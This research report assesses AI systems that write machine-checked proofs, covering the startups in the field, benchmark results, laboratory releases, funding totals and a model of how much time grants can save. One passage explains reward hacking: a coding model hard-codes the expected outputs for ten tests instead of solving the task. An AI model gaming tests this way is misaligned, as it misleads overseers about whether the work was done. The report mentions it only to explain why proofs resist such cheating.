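Lanyon AI's (2026) agent writes a single specification in the company's own formal language, and conventional software expands it into both the program and the proof. The founders chose this design because they worry that a program and a Lean proof may not match when a model writes them separately. The company calls a mismatch between code and specification "mathematically impossible". Even if that is true, the specification can still be wrong, because a language model writes it.

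Experts in the field have similar doubts about the other startups. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications could give developers a false sense of security. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says it spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws in the verified code with its own tests. He has a competing product, but his experience fits what happened with the verified compiler CompCert.

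### Who pays for a proof

Sequent, the smallest of the five, has the clearest example of a customer paying for a proof about software. In 2021 its chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced a bug into the compiler for Vyper, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Two years later, attackers used the bug to take more than $60m from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects.

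Curve is Sequent's first paying customer (Dina, 2026, *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*). Curve holds depositors' money in shared pools. For one type of pool, Sequent's tool has proved that no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set amount from depositors. Curve can have the limit proved again whenever it changes the code.

Verification is unusually easy to sell when the rule to be checked is simple to state and a bug can cost depositors millions of dollars within minutes. Most software companies rarely have to pay for their bugs, so they have less reason to buy it.

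The larger companies show less evidence of sales. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes Axiom as generating no revenue and says its likely customers are in quantitative finance. But Sacra's figure for Axiom's total funding is $100m lower than the sum of the two announced rounds, so Sacra's information may be out of date. Harmonic's funding announcements give no revenue figures. Logical Intelligence promised pilots in energy, manufacturing and semiconductors in early 2026, but these were for Kona, a reasoning system it sells alongside Aleph.

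Axiom's published work also differs from what its investors describe, which is checking every company's AI-generated code. The 12 results that Axiom lists from August to October 2026 are all pure mathematics, and four of the proofs assume that certain published results are correct. Axiom says the skill transfers to software, and its VERINA score gives some support to this claim.

Large companies use automated reasoning in ordinary software, but they don't necessarily buy it from startups. Barrett co-created cvc5, a free program that checks whether logical formulas can be true. He says Amazon runs it billions of times a day. A startup has to offer something companies like Amazon can't get from free tools and their own engineers.

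### What they share and what they owe to Lean

The startups give some of their work away. Harmonic has released its Olympiad proofs and made its geometry engine open source. Aristotle has proved several theorems that Mathlib lacked and found four false exercises in a textbook by Terence Tao. Axiom Math has opened to the public a service it uses to check and edit proofs in its own training (*Axiom Lean Engine*, 2026). &Truth plans to release its basic libraries. But customers use Aristotle through Harmonic's service, so anyone who builds on it depends on Harmonic to keep it running.

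Some of these companies would probably exist without donor-funded Lean. Harmonic started in 2023, the same year as Lean FRO, when Lean and Mathlib were already usable and donors had barely begun to improve them. Startups that verify software evidently have alternatives to Lean, since Sequent relies on the older proof assistant HOL4, the Theorem project used Rocq, and Lanyon AI has its own language.

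The mathematics companies depend much more on the Lean community's work. ZenML notes that Axiom's early research results came from areas where Mathlib already had enough definitions. Without Mathlib, Axiom would have had to write those definitions before it could prove anything, and in 2025 AI was much worse at writing them. But volunteers wrote most of them, and the large gift to Mathlib came only in July 2025, four months after Hong founded Axiom, so the company could probably have existed without the donors.

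The startups also compete with the donors for Lean experts. Before its public launch, Axiom advertised for them on the Lean community's forum, offering "top-of-market cash and equity packages". Such experts are scarce, as Buzzard has found at Imperial, so some of the investors' money pays for work that would otherwise have gone into the free library.

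## The view that frontier laboratories will deliver it anyway

Funders of AI that finds proofs face the objection that frontier laboratories will build it anyway, with more money and better models. ARIA largely accepted this objection when it cancelled its £18m award. If the objection is right, a grant for a better prover brings it forward by a few months at most, and funders should instead fund work the laboratories won't do.

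### Why a laboratory would build provers unasked

A proof in Lean is code. To write one, a model has to break a problem into parts, keep track of what it has already established, read error messages and fix the lines that caused them. Programming requires the same skills, and laboratories train their models heavily on it because customers pay for it. That training could therefore also make the models better at writing proofs.

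Laboratories also have reasons to train on proofs deliberately. A model that learns by trial and error needs tasks a computer can mark, and it may learn to cheat the marking, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing ten tests can write a program that recognises those ten inputs and prints the expected answers. Cheating is much harder with a proof, which has to cover every input. In ARIA's interview about the cancelled award, Dalrymple described frontier companies as "eager for new, challenging tasks" and expected them to train on ARIA's toolkit.

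Frontier laboratories also need harder tests. OpenAI expanded its evaluations on open research problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

### Specialists built inside the laboratories

The first big results came from systems that laboratories had built specifically for proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature in November, describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof automatically formalised 80 million mathematical statements and then learned by trial and error to prove them. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert, Mehta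 and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaProof had limits on other kinds of difficult problem.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, relied more on a general model, DeepSeek-V3, which could plan a proof in Lean but struggled to complete one. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used V3 to divide theorems into smaller claims and a model about a hundredth of its size to search for their proofs. They assembled the results into training examples for a new prover, which also learned from its own attempts.

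DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the test problems in MiniF2F, mostly from school competitions, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a harder set from university competitions. But Ren and colleagues also saw signs that formal proof was catching up with ordinary reasoning. On 15 school contest problems, DeepSeek-V3 found eight correct answers without proving them, while the prover proved six of the 15 when given the answers.

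The startups then moved well ahead. By 22 December 2025, Logical Intelligence's Aleph had solved 637 of 672 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of about $54 each, according to the company's *Aleph prover* (2025). General models were still far behind on formal mathematics. In March 2026, *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested them on problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, and the best model proved 33.5%.

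### A general model that debugs its own proofs

The best evidence for the by-product argument came three months later. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, used the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro with no extra training on proofs. When it had to write a complete proof in one go, it solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam exam, even with 128 attempts at each.

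The model's main obstacle was writing long stretches of Lean without a mistake, rather than the mathematics. Kung and colleagues also tested it on 60 olympiad-style problems that experts had written in Lean. Giving it a correct proof in ordinary language didn't increase the number of problems it could solve in 128 attempts.

Gemini then revised its proofs using Lean's error messages. With one attempt and up to 20 revisions, it proved 36.6% of the easier 30 problems, compared with 20% in 128 separate attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover trained specifically for Lean, proved 10% in separate attempts and only 6.6% with revisions. Gemini's training on code probably helped, since fixing code from error messages is ordinary programming.

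The full system, LEAP, also plans. Suppose it has to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and a direct attempt fails. The model might propose two lemmas, that n³ − n is even and that it is divisible by 3, and write a sketch that derives the theorem from them. Lean checks the sketch while both lemmas are still unproved. Each lemma then becomes a goal of its own. Both are easy once the model notices that

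n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1),

because any three consecutive whole numbers include an even number and a multiple of 3. LEAP stores every lemma it proves, so it can abandon one plan and reuse the lemma in another. Without this shared memory, its score on the harder 30 problems fell from 56.7% to 40%. Another AI reviewer rejects plans whose lemmas are no easier than the theorem. When Kung and colleagues removed the reviewer, LEAP failed eight times on a problem it had previously solved. In one failed attempt it had proposed the original theorem as a lemma for itself.

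| System | Putnam 2025, out of 12 | Olympiad-style, easier 30 | Olympiad-style, harder 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one go (general) | 0 | 20% | 3.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (specialised) | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Aristotle (specialised) | 9 | 76.7% | 20% |
| AxiomProver (specialised) | 12 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Numina-Lean-Agent (general models with tools) | 12 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP (general model with tools) | 12 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

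Kung and colleagues ran most of these tests themselves, allowing different systems different numbers of attempts, and they created the olympiad-style benchmark. Although Gemini had no extra proof training, Google may have included Lean in its original training, so some of the ability may have been deliberate rather than a by-product. That distinction hardly matters to a funder deciding whether a grant for provers is needed, because Google paid for the ability in either case.

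Specialised training still gets more out of a small model. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that its four-billion-parameter model proves 86.1% of the MiniF2F test problems in 32 attempts. DeepSeek's prover, about 167 times larger, proves 82.4%. In *MathAdv* (2026), training for Lean raised an older DeepSeek prover's score from 1.25% to 11.25%, while the general model GPT-5.4 was only modestly accurate. These results matter to a university that wants to run a prover on its own machines. They are weaker evidence that specialists will find the hardest proofs first, because Pythagoras-Prover's best result on PutnamBench was 93 of 672 problems.

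### OpenAI's ten proofs and 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science, each open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the published Lean proofs contain no "sorry". According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's staff helped with the formalisation but did not write the mathematical arguments.

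OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) points out that it did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Lean can't detect missing citations.

The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model found the solution in about 88 hours, then formalised and verified it in another 17. The year before, an expert could take weeks to formalise a single page.

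On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed, unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is around 156 formalised results.

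Much of the rest had received less checking. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others.

OpenAI's claims had little outside confirmation in October. Mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous ones, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports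 that the panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results. OpenAI published computing estimates but not the prompts or the model's name.

Anyone can run Lean on the formalised results, but mathematicians would still have to compare the formal statements with the manuscripts and judge whether the results are new. The Riemann Hypothesis proof from Anthropic's mathematician has stronger support because Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified it.

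The redundancy argument does not depend on all 722 manuscripts being correct. Even if only the formalised results turn out to be correct, a frontier laboratory still produced a large collection of machine-checked research mathematics for its own reasons, seven months after DARPA chose its teams.

### How long the specialists stayed ahead

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) compares specialised and general systems on the same 100 private problems. The problems are at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, and experts wrote and reviewed the Lean statements. A general model can search Mathlib and test its code in Lean for up to 40 turns, without internet access. These are some of the scores published on 29 October 2026:

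| System | Problems proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (general) | 100 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general) | 100 | $0.96 |
| AlephProver (specialised) | 100 | $9.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra (general) | 99 | $1.71 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (general) | 99 | $0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 (general) | 95 | $5.23 |
| Aristotle (specialised) | 86 | Not recorded |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February preview (general) | 26 | $0.78 |

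Aleph matches the best general models but costs about 17 times as much per problem as the cheapest of them. Google's general models went from 26 proofs to 99 within the year, at the same average cost.

The conditions differed, mostly in the specialists' favour. Aristotle and Aleph could submit separate helper lemmas, while the general models had to fit everything into one proof. Aristotle also searched the web on 60 of the problems because Vals AI could not turn this off. Aleph scored 99 on its first run and reached 100 after its developer asked for a larger budget. But Aristotle's score may come from an older version. Vals AI also notes that no language model has proved one of the problems, which contradicts the perfect scores, but it probably wrote this before testing the newest models.

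AxiomProver, a specialist system, solved all 12 Putnam problems within days of the exam on 6 December 2025, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. By April 2026, Numina-Lean-Agent, an open-source system that uses general models, had also solved all 12, as *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes. AxiomProver's lead over general models therefore lasted at most about four months.

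Harmonic claimed in an Eco article from around March 2026 that Aristotle led ProofBench by 15 percentage points. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, now scores nine points higher than Aristotle. Scores from different versions of ProofBench aren't comparable, so the size of the early lead is uncertain, but the lead seems to have disappeared about three months after the article.

Aleph's lead was larger. In May 2026 it proved 14 of 41 theorems from recent research papers, while Aristotle and the general model GPT-5.5 proved seven each, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover*. By late October, general models had caught up with Aleph on ProofBench, but that benchmark's problems come from textbooks and exams and are presumably easier.

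In mathematics, specialised teams have tended to stay ahead of frontier laboratories for a few months, even when they were startups with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A university team with $5m and a three-year contract is unlikely to stay ahead for longer.

For software, the evidence is older and thinner. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests proofs inside existing Lean projects, each with its own definitions. The general models propose a proof, see what Lean rejects and try again, while Aristotle uses its own internal loop. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* gives results from May 2026, in which Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched Aristotle but was well behind Aleph. Gemini 3 Pro is older than the model that proves 26 of the ProofBench problems, so this comparison can't show whether Aleph would still be ahead of newer general models. Theorem's project with Anthropic at least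 shows that a general model can do useful work in software verification.

### What "by default" already contains

One reply is that the laboratories' success depends on work that others gave them for free. Every model on ProofBench searches Mathlib and tests its proofs in Lean. Kung and colleagues modelled LEAP's planning on Lean Blueprint, a tool that mathematicians use to divide large formalisation projects into lemmas. Without these resources, the laboratories would have had to build their own first and would have succeeded later.

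This reply is true of the past, but it is a better argument for the work of Lean's volunteers and early developers than for another grant. Lean and Mathlib were already usable when philanthropists began to fund them, and a frontier laboratory could have afforded a substitute. The reply is also not a reason to fund *provers*, which have received much of DARPA's and the investors' money.

The case for outside funding is stronger for proof checking, which laboratories can't easily provide for themselves because they benefit from it only if somebody else controls it. If OpenAI wrote both a proof and the only program that could check it, outsiders would have to trust OpenAI. Leonardo de Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users can export a Lean proof and run it through several different checkers. Two of these have been formally verified, and he expects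 a third soon. Lean also has a public leaderboard that automatically verifies submitted solutions.

### Mathematics has more ready-made tasks

The other reply is that laboratories train for what they can measure, and mathematics is much easier to measure than software. Textbooks, competitions and research papers contain huge numbers of precise statements, so AlphaProof could get 80 million of them. Most programs come with no precise statement of what they should do, which is partly why Metz describes training AI to verify code as significantly harder. A model could score 100% on ProofBench and still be poor at proving that a payroll system works.

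I think this is the more serious reply, but laboratories are already working on the problem.

According to Metz, Anthropic and OpenAI both want to verify software with Lean. They also sell coding tools to customers who would like fewer bugs. They can create tasks from existing material, as Theorem and Anthropic did with the fuzz tests of open-source libraries.

Public money could speed this up by paying for tasks that laboratories can train their models on. Dalrymple suggested that ARIA's open-source toolkit could include worked examples for this purpose, such as a verified firewall. If training on them made the models good at verifying firewalls, ARIA would deserve part of the credit, even though the laboratories had paid for all the training.

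### A test that would separate the two views

If proof ability is a by-product of general training, new models should get better at proofs about every kind of software as they get better at programming. If it depends on ready-made tasks, they should lag on kinds of software with few verified examples.

A funder could test this with a set of programs and expert-written specifications. Half would come from fields with plenty of published verified code, such as cryptography and compilers, and half from fields with very little, such as payroll and hospital scheduling. The experts would match the two halves for program size and proof length, and the funder would run each new general model on both. The set would have to stay private, because laboratories could train on anything published.

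If models did about equally well on both halves of the test, laboratories would not need anyone to supply tasks, and the redundancy argument would hold for software as well as mathematics. If models kept doing much worse on payroll and hospital scheduling over several generations, the missing tasks would be an obstacle that a grant could remove. Running the models would be cheap, since Claude Sonnet 5.5's whole ProofBench run cost about $56, and most of the money would go to the experts who write the specifications.

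ARIA's cybersecurity teams, which can choose their own AI, will provide a rougher test by the end of 2027. If they succeed with general models and the existing version of Lean, that will be evidence against paying for specialised provers. If they first have to build their own provers or large sets of training examples, their success will weaken the view that laboratories would have delivered the ability anyway.

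## How large the sums are and how much time they could buy

Governments, donors and investors have announced about $800m for AI-assisted verification since 2023, with more than four-fifths of it coming from investors. How much time the money buys depends mainly on what frontier laboratories spend on the same work. A few million more could speed the work up a lot if they spend very little, but will hardly do so if they already spend billions.

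### The sums side by side

Investors have also backed Pramaana Labs, which raised $27m in June 2026. According to Business Standard's *Pramaana Labs raises $27 million in seed funding led by Khosla Ventures*, the company translates tax codes, clinical protocols and financial rules into a formal language. When a customer asks a question, its system either attaches a machine-checkable proof to the answer or names the rule that prevents a proof.

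| Kind | Programme or recipient | Sum | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m (about $79m) | 2024 to December 2027 | Committed |
| Public | DARPA expMath, three announced awards | $10.2m | About three years from 2026 | Committed |
| Public | DARPA expMath, ten other awards | Not published, perhaps $26m to $50m | About three years from 2026 | Committed |
| Philanthropic | AI for Math Fund, 2025 awards | $18m | From September 2025 | Awarded |
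| Philanthropic | AI for Math Fund, 2026 round | $13.5m | Mostly grants of one to two years | Committed |
| Philanthropic | Alex Gerko's gift to Lean FRO and Mathlib | $10m | From July 2025 | Donated |
| Philanthropic | Sloan Foundation grant for Lean | $2m | From 2023 | Awarded |
| Commercial | Harmonic | $295m | September 2024 to November 2025 | Raised |
| Commercial | Axiom Math | $264m | October 2025 to March 2026 | Raised |
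| Commercial | &Truth | $70m | October 2026 | Raised |
| Commercial | Pramaana Labs | $27m | June 2026 | Raised |
| Commercial | Lanyon AI and Sequent | $12.8m | August and November 2026 | Raised |

The true total is higher than $800m, because that figure leaves out the ten expMath awards whose value is only an estimate. It also leaves out Amazon's gift to Lean FRO and the money behind companies such as Theorem and Math Inc., since nobody has published those sums.

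None of these figures measures actual spending. When DARPA signed a $5m contract with UCLA in March 2026, it had set aside only 9% of the money, according to HigherGov. ARIA offered £18m for a machine-learning institution and then used the money for something else. The startups have their investors' money but don't publish how quickly they are spending it.

Philanthropic and commercial money are also hard to separate. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that Sequent's backers include Metaplanet, the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. &Truth is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Kim writes that it describes its unnamed investors as leaders in AI safety and venture capital. Some of these investors may accept lower returns than an ordinary fund would, and might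 otherwise have given the money to a nonprofit.

Some larger public budgets are related to this field but don't belong in the table. ARIA's £49.8m Scaling Trust programme is meant to let AI agents deal securely with one another. It funds some research into provable guarantees, but it mostly has other aims. In October 2026 the British government announced about £600m, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI. CNA's list of the items includes £130m for cyber defence but no mention of formal verification.

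DARPA's published budget doesn't give a separate figure for expMath. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes a basic-research line for which the agency requested $360.5m in the 2026 financial year. The line includes AI-driven mathematics, quantum computing, new materials and battlefield medicine. If expMath is part of this line, its yearly cost must be a small fraction of the total.

### Three-year totals and one-year costs

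Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12bn last year, according to CNA. The funders' $800m covers several years, and even the full amount is less than 7% of what Anthropic spent in that one year.

The sums cover different periods, so annual figures give a fairer comparison. ARIA's £59m over about four years is roughly $20m a year. DARPA's expMath probably costs $12m to $20m a year. The AI for Math Fund's $31.5m is about $10m a year if the last grants end in 2028. Gerko's gift is about $3m a year if it lasts until Lean FRO's planned end, also in 2028. Public and philanthropic money together comes to about $50m a year, which would have covered Anthropic's expenses for a day and a half.

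The startups' yearly spending is more of a guess. Sacra reports that Axiom's first $64m was enough for more than 24 months, so the company planned to spend less than $32m a year. If all six startups spread what they have raised over two years, together they spend about $335m a year. That brings the total to around $385m a year, enough to cover 12 days of Anthropic's expenses.

The sums are small compared with a laboratory's whole budget. But most of that budget goes to work unrelated to proofs, such as answering customers' questions, so the comparison can't measure how much the funders' money speeds up verification.

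### A simple model of the time saved

The model below is this report's own and comes from no published study. It has three quantities:

- D is what laboratories and others would spend each year on the relevant work anyway.
- F is the extra funding each year.
- T is how long the capability would take to arrive without the extra funding.

Assume that the speed of progress grows with the square root of yearly spending, so four times the money doubles the speed. Doubling the money doesn't double the speed because some of the new teams repeat each other's work, and some steps can't start until others finish. The total work is the same with or without the funding. If T′ is the shorter wait, then

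T × √D = T′ × √(D + F),

and therefore

T′ = T × (D / (D + F))^0.5.

The table shows how many months two levels of funding would save on a capability that would otherwise arrive in 24 months. The lower level is roughly what governments and donors now provide, and the higher level is four times that.

| Existing yearly spending (D) | Saved by $50m a year | Saved by $200m a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | 7.0 months | 13.3 months |
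| $200m | 2.5 months | 7.0 months |
| $1bn | 0.6 months | 2.1 months |
| $12bn | Under 0.1 months | 0.2 months |

If D is $1bn, an extra $200m a year saves two months and costs about $365m by the time the capability arrives, or about $175m per month saved. If D is $50m, the same yearly funding saves 13 months and costs about $180m in total because the work finishes sooner. That is less than $14m per month saved.

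The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, but changing it affects the result less than changing D. When D is $1bn, an extra $200m would save one month with an exponent of 0.25, two months with 0.5, and four months if progress were proportional to spending. With the exponent kept at 0.5, lowering D from $1bn to $50m raises the saving from two months to 13.

The calculation also assumes all spending is equally useful. A grant saves less time than the table shows if it duplicates a laboratory's work, and can save much more if it funds something the laboratories lack.

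### How much laboratories spend on verification

Laboratories don't publish a breakdown of their annual costs by research topic, so the evidence for the model's most important input is indirect.

Running a prover is cheap. OpenAI put the cost of its ten solved problems at less than $2,000 each. If the roughly 4,000 problems it later gave to an unreleased model cost about the same each, the total was less than $8m. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI used different models for the two projects, and it excludes the cost of training them.

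Training costs far more, and it isn't obvious how much of it belongs in D. The Gemini model inside LEAP had no extra training on proofs, so on a narrow count Google spent almost nothing on its ability to prove theorems. On a broad count, a large part of what Google spent on the model's general training was relevant, because the model couldn't have proved theorems without that training, which included a lot of code.

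For mathematical proofs, the broad count, which includes spending on general models, fits the evidence better. General models have caught up with specialist models on ProofBench because laboratories improved them overall. The spending that determines how soon AI can do these proofs is therefore probably at least $1bn a year across the industry, and another $200m would save two months at most.

If progress depended on dedicated teams, D would be much lower. Axiom solved all 12 Putnam problems about two months after announcing its $64m funding round, and it planned to spend less than $32m a year. A few laboratories with teams of that size would together spend perhaps $100m to $200m, so an extra $200m would save seven months or more.

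Deploying verified software may attract even less funding. Inc. Russia reports that large technology companies are adopting formal verification cautiously because it is slow and expensive. Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to update it cautiously because the audits take so long. If laboratories and their customers spend only $50m a year on deployment, outside funding could save many months, provided that a lack of money is what holds it back.

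A single laboratory could also change D overnight. As part of the British package, OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200m of model credits for biosecurity, more than three times the budget of Safeguarded AI. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but an offer of that size to verification teams would exceed what those teams now receive from governments and donors in a year. A public funder might achieve more by negotiating such an offer than by starting another grant programme.

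Laboratories could settle much of this by publishing how many staff work on verification and how much computing they use for it. Funders who buy computing from them are well placed to request these figures.

### If laboratory spending keeps growing

The table assumes that D stays constant throughout the wait. But AI spending has been rising quickly, and a fixed grant becomes a smaller share of a growing total.

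With changing spending, the work done is the sum of the speeds over the whole period, so the equation becomes

∫₀ᵀ √D(t) dt = ∫₀ᵀ′ √(D(t) + F) dt.

Suppose D doubles every year, with the wait without the grant still 24 months and the grant still $200m a year. The saving then falls from 13 months to about nine if D starts at $50m, and from two months to less than one if D starts at $1bn.

If D doubles every six months, the savings are only about five months in the first case and ten days in the second. A laboratory whose spending grows this fast does most of its work near the end. A grant may finish work in its first six months that the laboratory would need only a few weeks to do in the final year.

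This is close to Dalrymple's reason for cancelling ARIA's machine-learning award, which would have run for two years at a fixed budget.

### Paying for what laboratories need but don't buy

The model's result is very different when usable verification needs two things and laboratories pay for only one. Suppose laboratories spend $1bn a year on good provers, which will be ready in 24 months. Others spend $10m a year on a shared library of specifications for ordinary software, which will take 36 months. Usable verification needs both, so it arrives after 36 months.

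A donor has $20m a year. Spent on provers, it makes them ready about a week sooner, but everyone still has to wait for the library, so usable verification arrives no earlier. Spent on the library, it shortens the wait to

36 × (10 / 30)^0.5 ≈ 21 months.

The provers are now the slower part, so usable verification arrives after 24 months instead of 36. The donor has saved a year with a tenth of the money that saved two months in the earlier example.

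The numbers are invented, but this is the best argument for modest grants. The donor should look for projects like paying reviewers at Mathlib or creating a common format for ARIA's toolkit. Renaissance Philanthropy calls the $31.5m AI for Math Fund one of the largest philanthropic commitments ever made to AI tools for mathematics. With so little philanthropic money in the field, another few million dollars is a large increase.

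Some of DARPA's money may work this way too. Harmonic, Axiom, Math Inc. and two other startups presented their technology at the opening event for the agency's mathematics programme, according to DARPA's *expMath*. University teams that use these tools can spend their grants on evaluation or on studying how mathematicians work, instead of building another prover.

The gain disappears if a laboratory pays for the missing part itself. In the example, suppose a laboratory started spending $200m a year on the library after 12 months. The remaining 24 months of work would then take about five months, and the library would be ready before the provers without the donor's help. Such a grant is safest when a laboratory's money can't easily replace it, for instance because rival companies have to agree on a standard that none of them controls.

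### Waiting for the money to arrive

Funding can't save time until someone receives it. Constantin announced the AI for Math Fund on 5 December 2024 and asked for short applications by 10 January 2025. *AI For Math Fund Announces $18 Million In Grants* (Asanache, 2025) dates the awards to 17 September 2025, a little over nine months after the launch.

DARPA took longer. The first notice of its expMath program was dated 7 February 2025, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces expMath program*. The agency planned to start work nearly 11 months later, on 1 January 2026. But UCLA's contract didn't begin until 18 March 2026, more than 13 months after the notice.

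The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every four months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At that rate, the tasks became about five times longer while the AI for Math Fund chose its winners, and about ten times longer between DARPA's notice and UCLA's first day of work. METR measures programming rather than proof, but an applicant's description of AI's limits in early 2025 was probably wrong by the time the grant began.

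In the model, a funding delay reduces the time saved in proportion to the delay's share of the wait for the capability. If the capability is 24 months away and the money arrives after nine months, three-eighths of the saving is lost. With D at $50m and F at $200m, the saving falls from 13 months to eight, and a 13-month delay would reduce it to six. If the capability is only a year away, a nine-month delay removes three-quarters of the saving, and a 13-month delay removes all of it.

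Public agencies can be faster. ARIA listed eight cybersecurity projects less than five months after it opened the call for them. DARPA issued *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), a call for research on how AI agents communicate, on 7 April and estimated that work would start on 15 September. That schedule allows three months between the proposal deadline and the start of work, compared with the eight months DARPA needed for expMath.

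Awarding money faster can also commit a funder to work it later decides against. ARIA could move its £18m to tooling because it had not yet chosen a winner. A faster competition would have committed it to two years of work that its director no longer thought worthwhile. Short grants reduce this risk, and so does committing the money in stages, as DARPA does.

### What economists have found about public research money

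The model adds F to D and assumes that F doesn't change D. In practice, a company might cut its own research when the government pays for something similar, or do more because the public work makes that research more productive.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*. Governments tend to support industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison could overstate the effect of public money. To avoid this, they used changes in defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and foreign threats. They applied the method to industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and to individual firms in France. A 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%.

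This is good evidence that public research money doesn't generally push out private money, but the percentage can't simply be applied to verification. Governments now spend perhaps $35m a year on the programmes in the table, so a 10% rise would be $3.5m. If companies spend $1bn a year, a 5% rise would add $50m, or about $14 for every extra public dollar. It is implausible that such a small grant would draw in that much company money. The estimate comes from established industries with a long history of government support, while public funding for AI verification has only just begun.

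The reasons behind the result are more useful than the number. Public research can encourage private research by covering large costs that many firms share, by spreading knowledge, or by helping firms that are short of cash. Frontier laboratories aren't short of cash, but they share the cost of Lean and Mathlib with everyone else, so money for free tools is more likely to draw in private spending than money for another prover. Amazon's donation to Lean FRO is consistent with this.

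Research funding may also raise scientists' pay without producing more science. Moretti and his colleagues found that companies also employed more researchers, so the money didn't go only to higher pay. This finding is less reassuring for projects that need Lean experts, who are scarce. A funder who doubles salaries this year will mostly move people from one project to another.

Evidence on agencies modelled on DARPA is thinner. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) identify the model's main features as flexible organisation and programme directors with wide powers to choose, manage and stop projects. Dalrymple used this kind of power to stop a competition close to its deadline. Azoulay and colleagues think the model works best for young technologies that could improve quickly and that existing funders serve badly. AI that finds proofs fitted this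 description much better in 2023, before investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into it.

Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and Anadón (2020) measured the results of one such agency, ARPA-E in the US, in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy*. They followed 25 startups that the agency funded in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants and with other clean-energy startups. The funded startups patented about twice as much as the other clean-energy startups. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other clean-energy startups.

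The study is small, and ARPA-E may have picked companies that were already more inventive. Patents are also a poor measure of timing, because a company can patent something that a competitor would have invented a month later. Still, the study suggests that this kind of agency is better at producing inventions than at getting them into use. The deployment help that ARIA offers its cybersecurity teams therefore matters more to the programme than its share of the budget would suggest.

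## Whether the same money also speeds dangerous capabilities

Funding could bring verification forward by several months without changing whether it arrives before autonomous cyberattack, if it brings cyberattack forward by nearly as much. This is plausible because proving that a program is secure requires an AI to consider every state the program can reach, including the states its designers overlooked, which attackers also look for. Training on proofs might also make a model better at general reasoning and coding, both of which are useful for cyberattack.

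### What the funders hope for

Several funders hope AI will improve at more than verification, though none wants better cyberattacks. In the interview about its cancelled award, ARIA said it would release its toolkit as open source "so frontier AI labs can use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities". Dalrymple called this a win-win, because models trained on the tools would later use them better. ARIA can't control what else those models learn from that training.

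At the launch of the AI for Math Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy's chief executive, Tom Kalil, said that combining AI and mathematics could advance "the reasoning capability of AI systems", as well as mathematics and verifiable code. Better general reasoning is therefore one of the fund's intended benefits.

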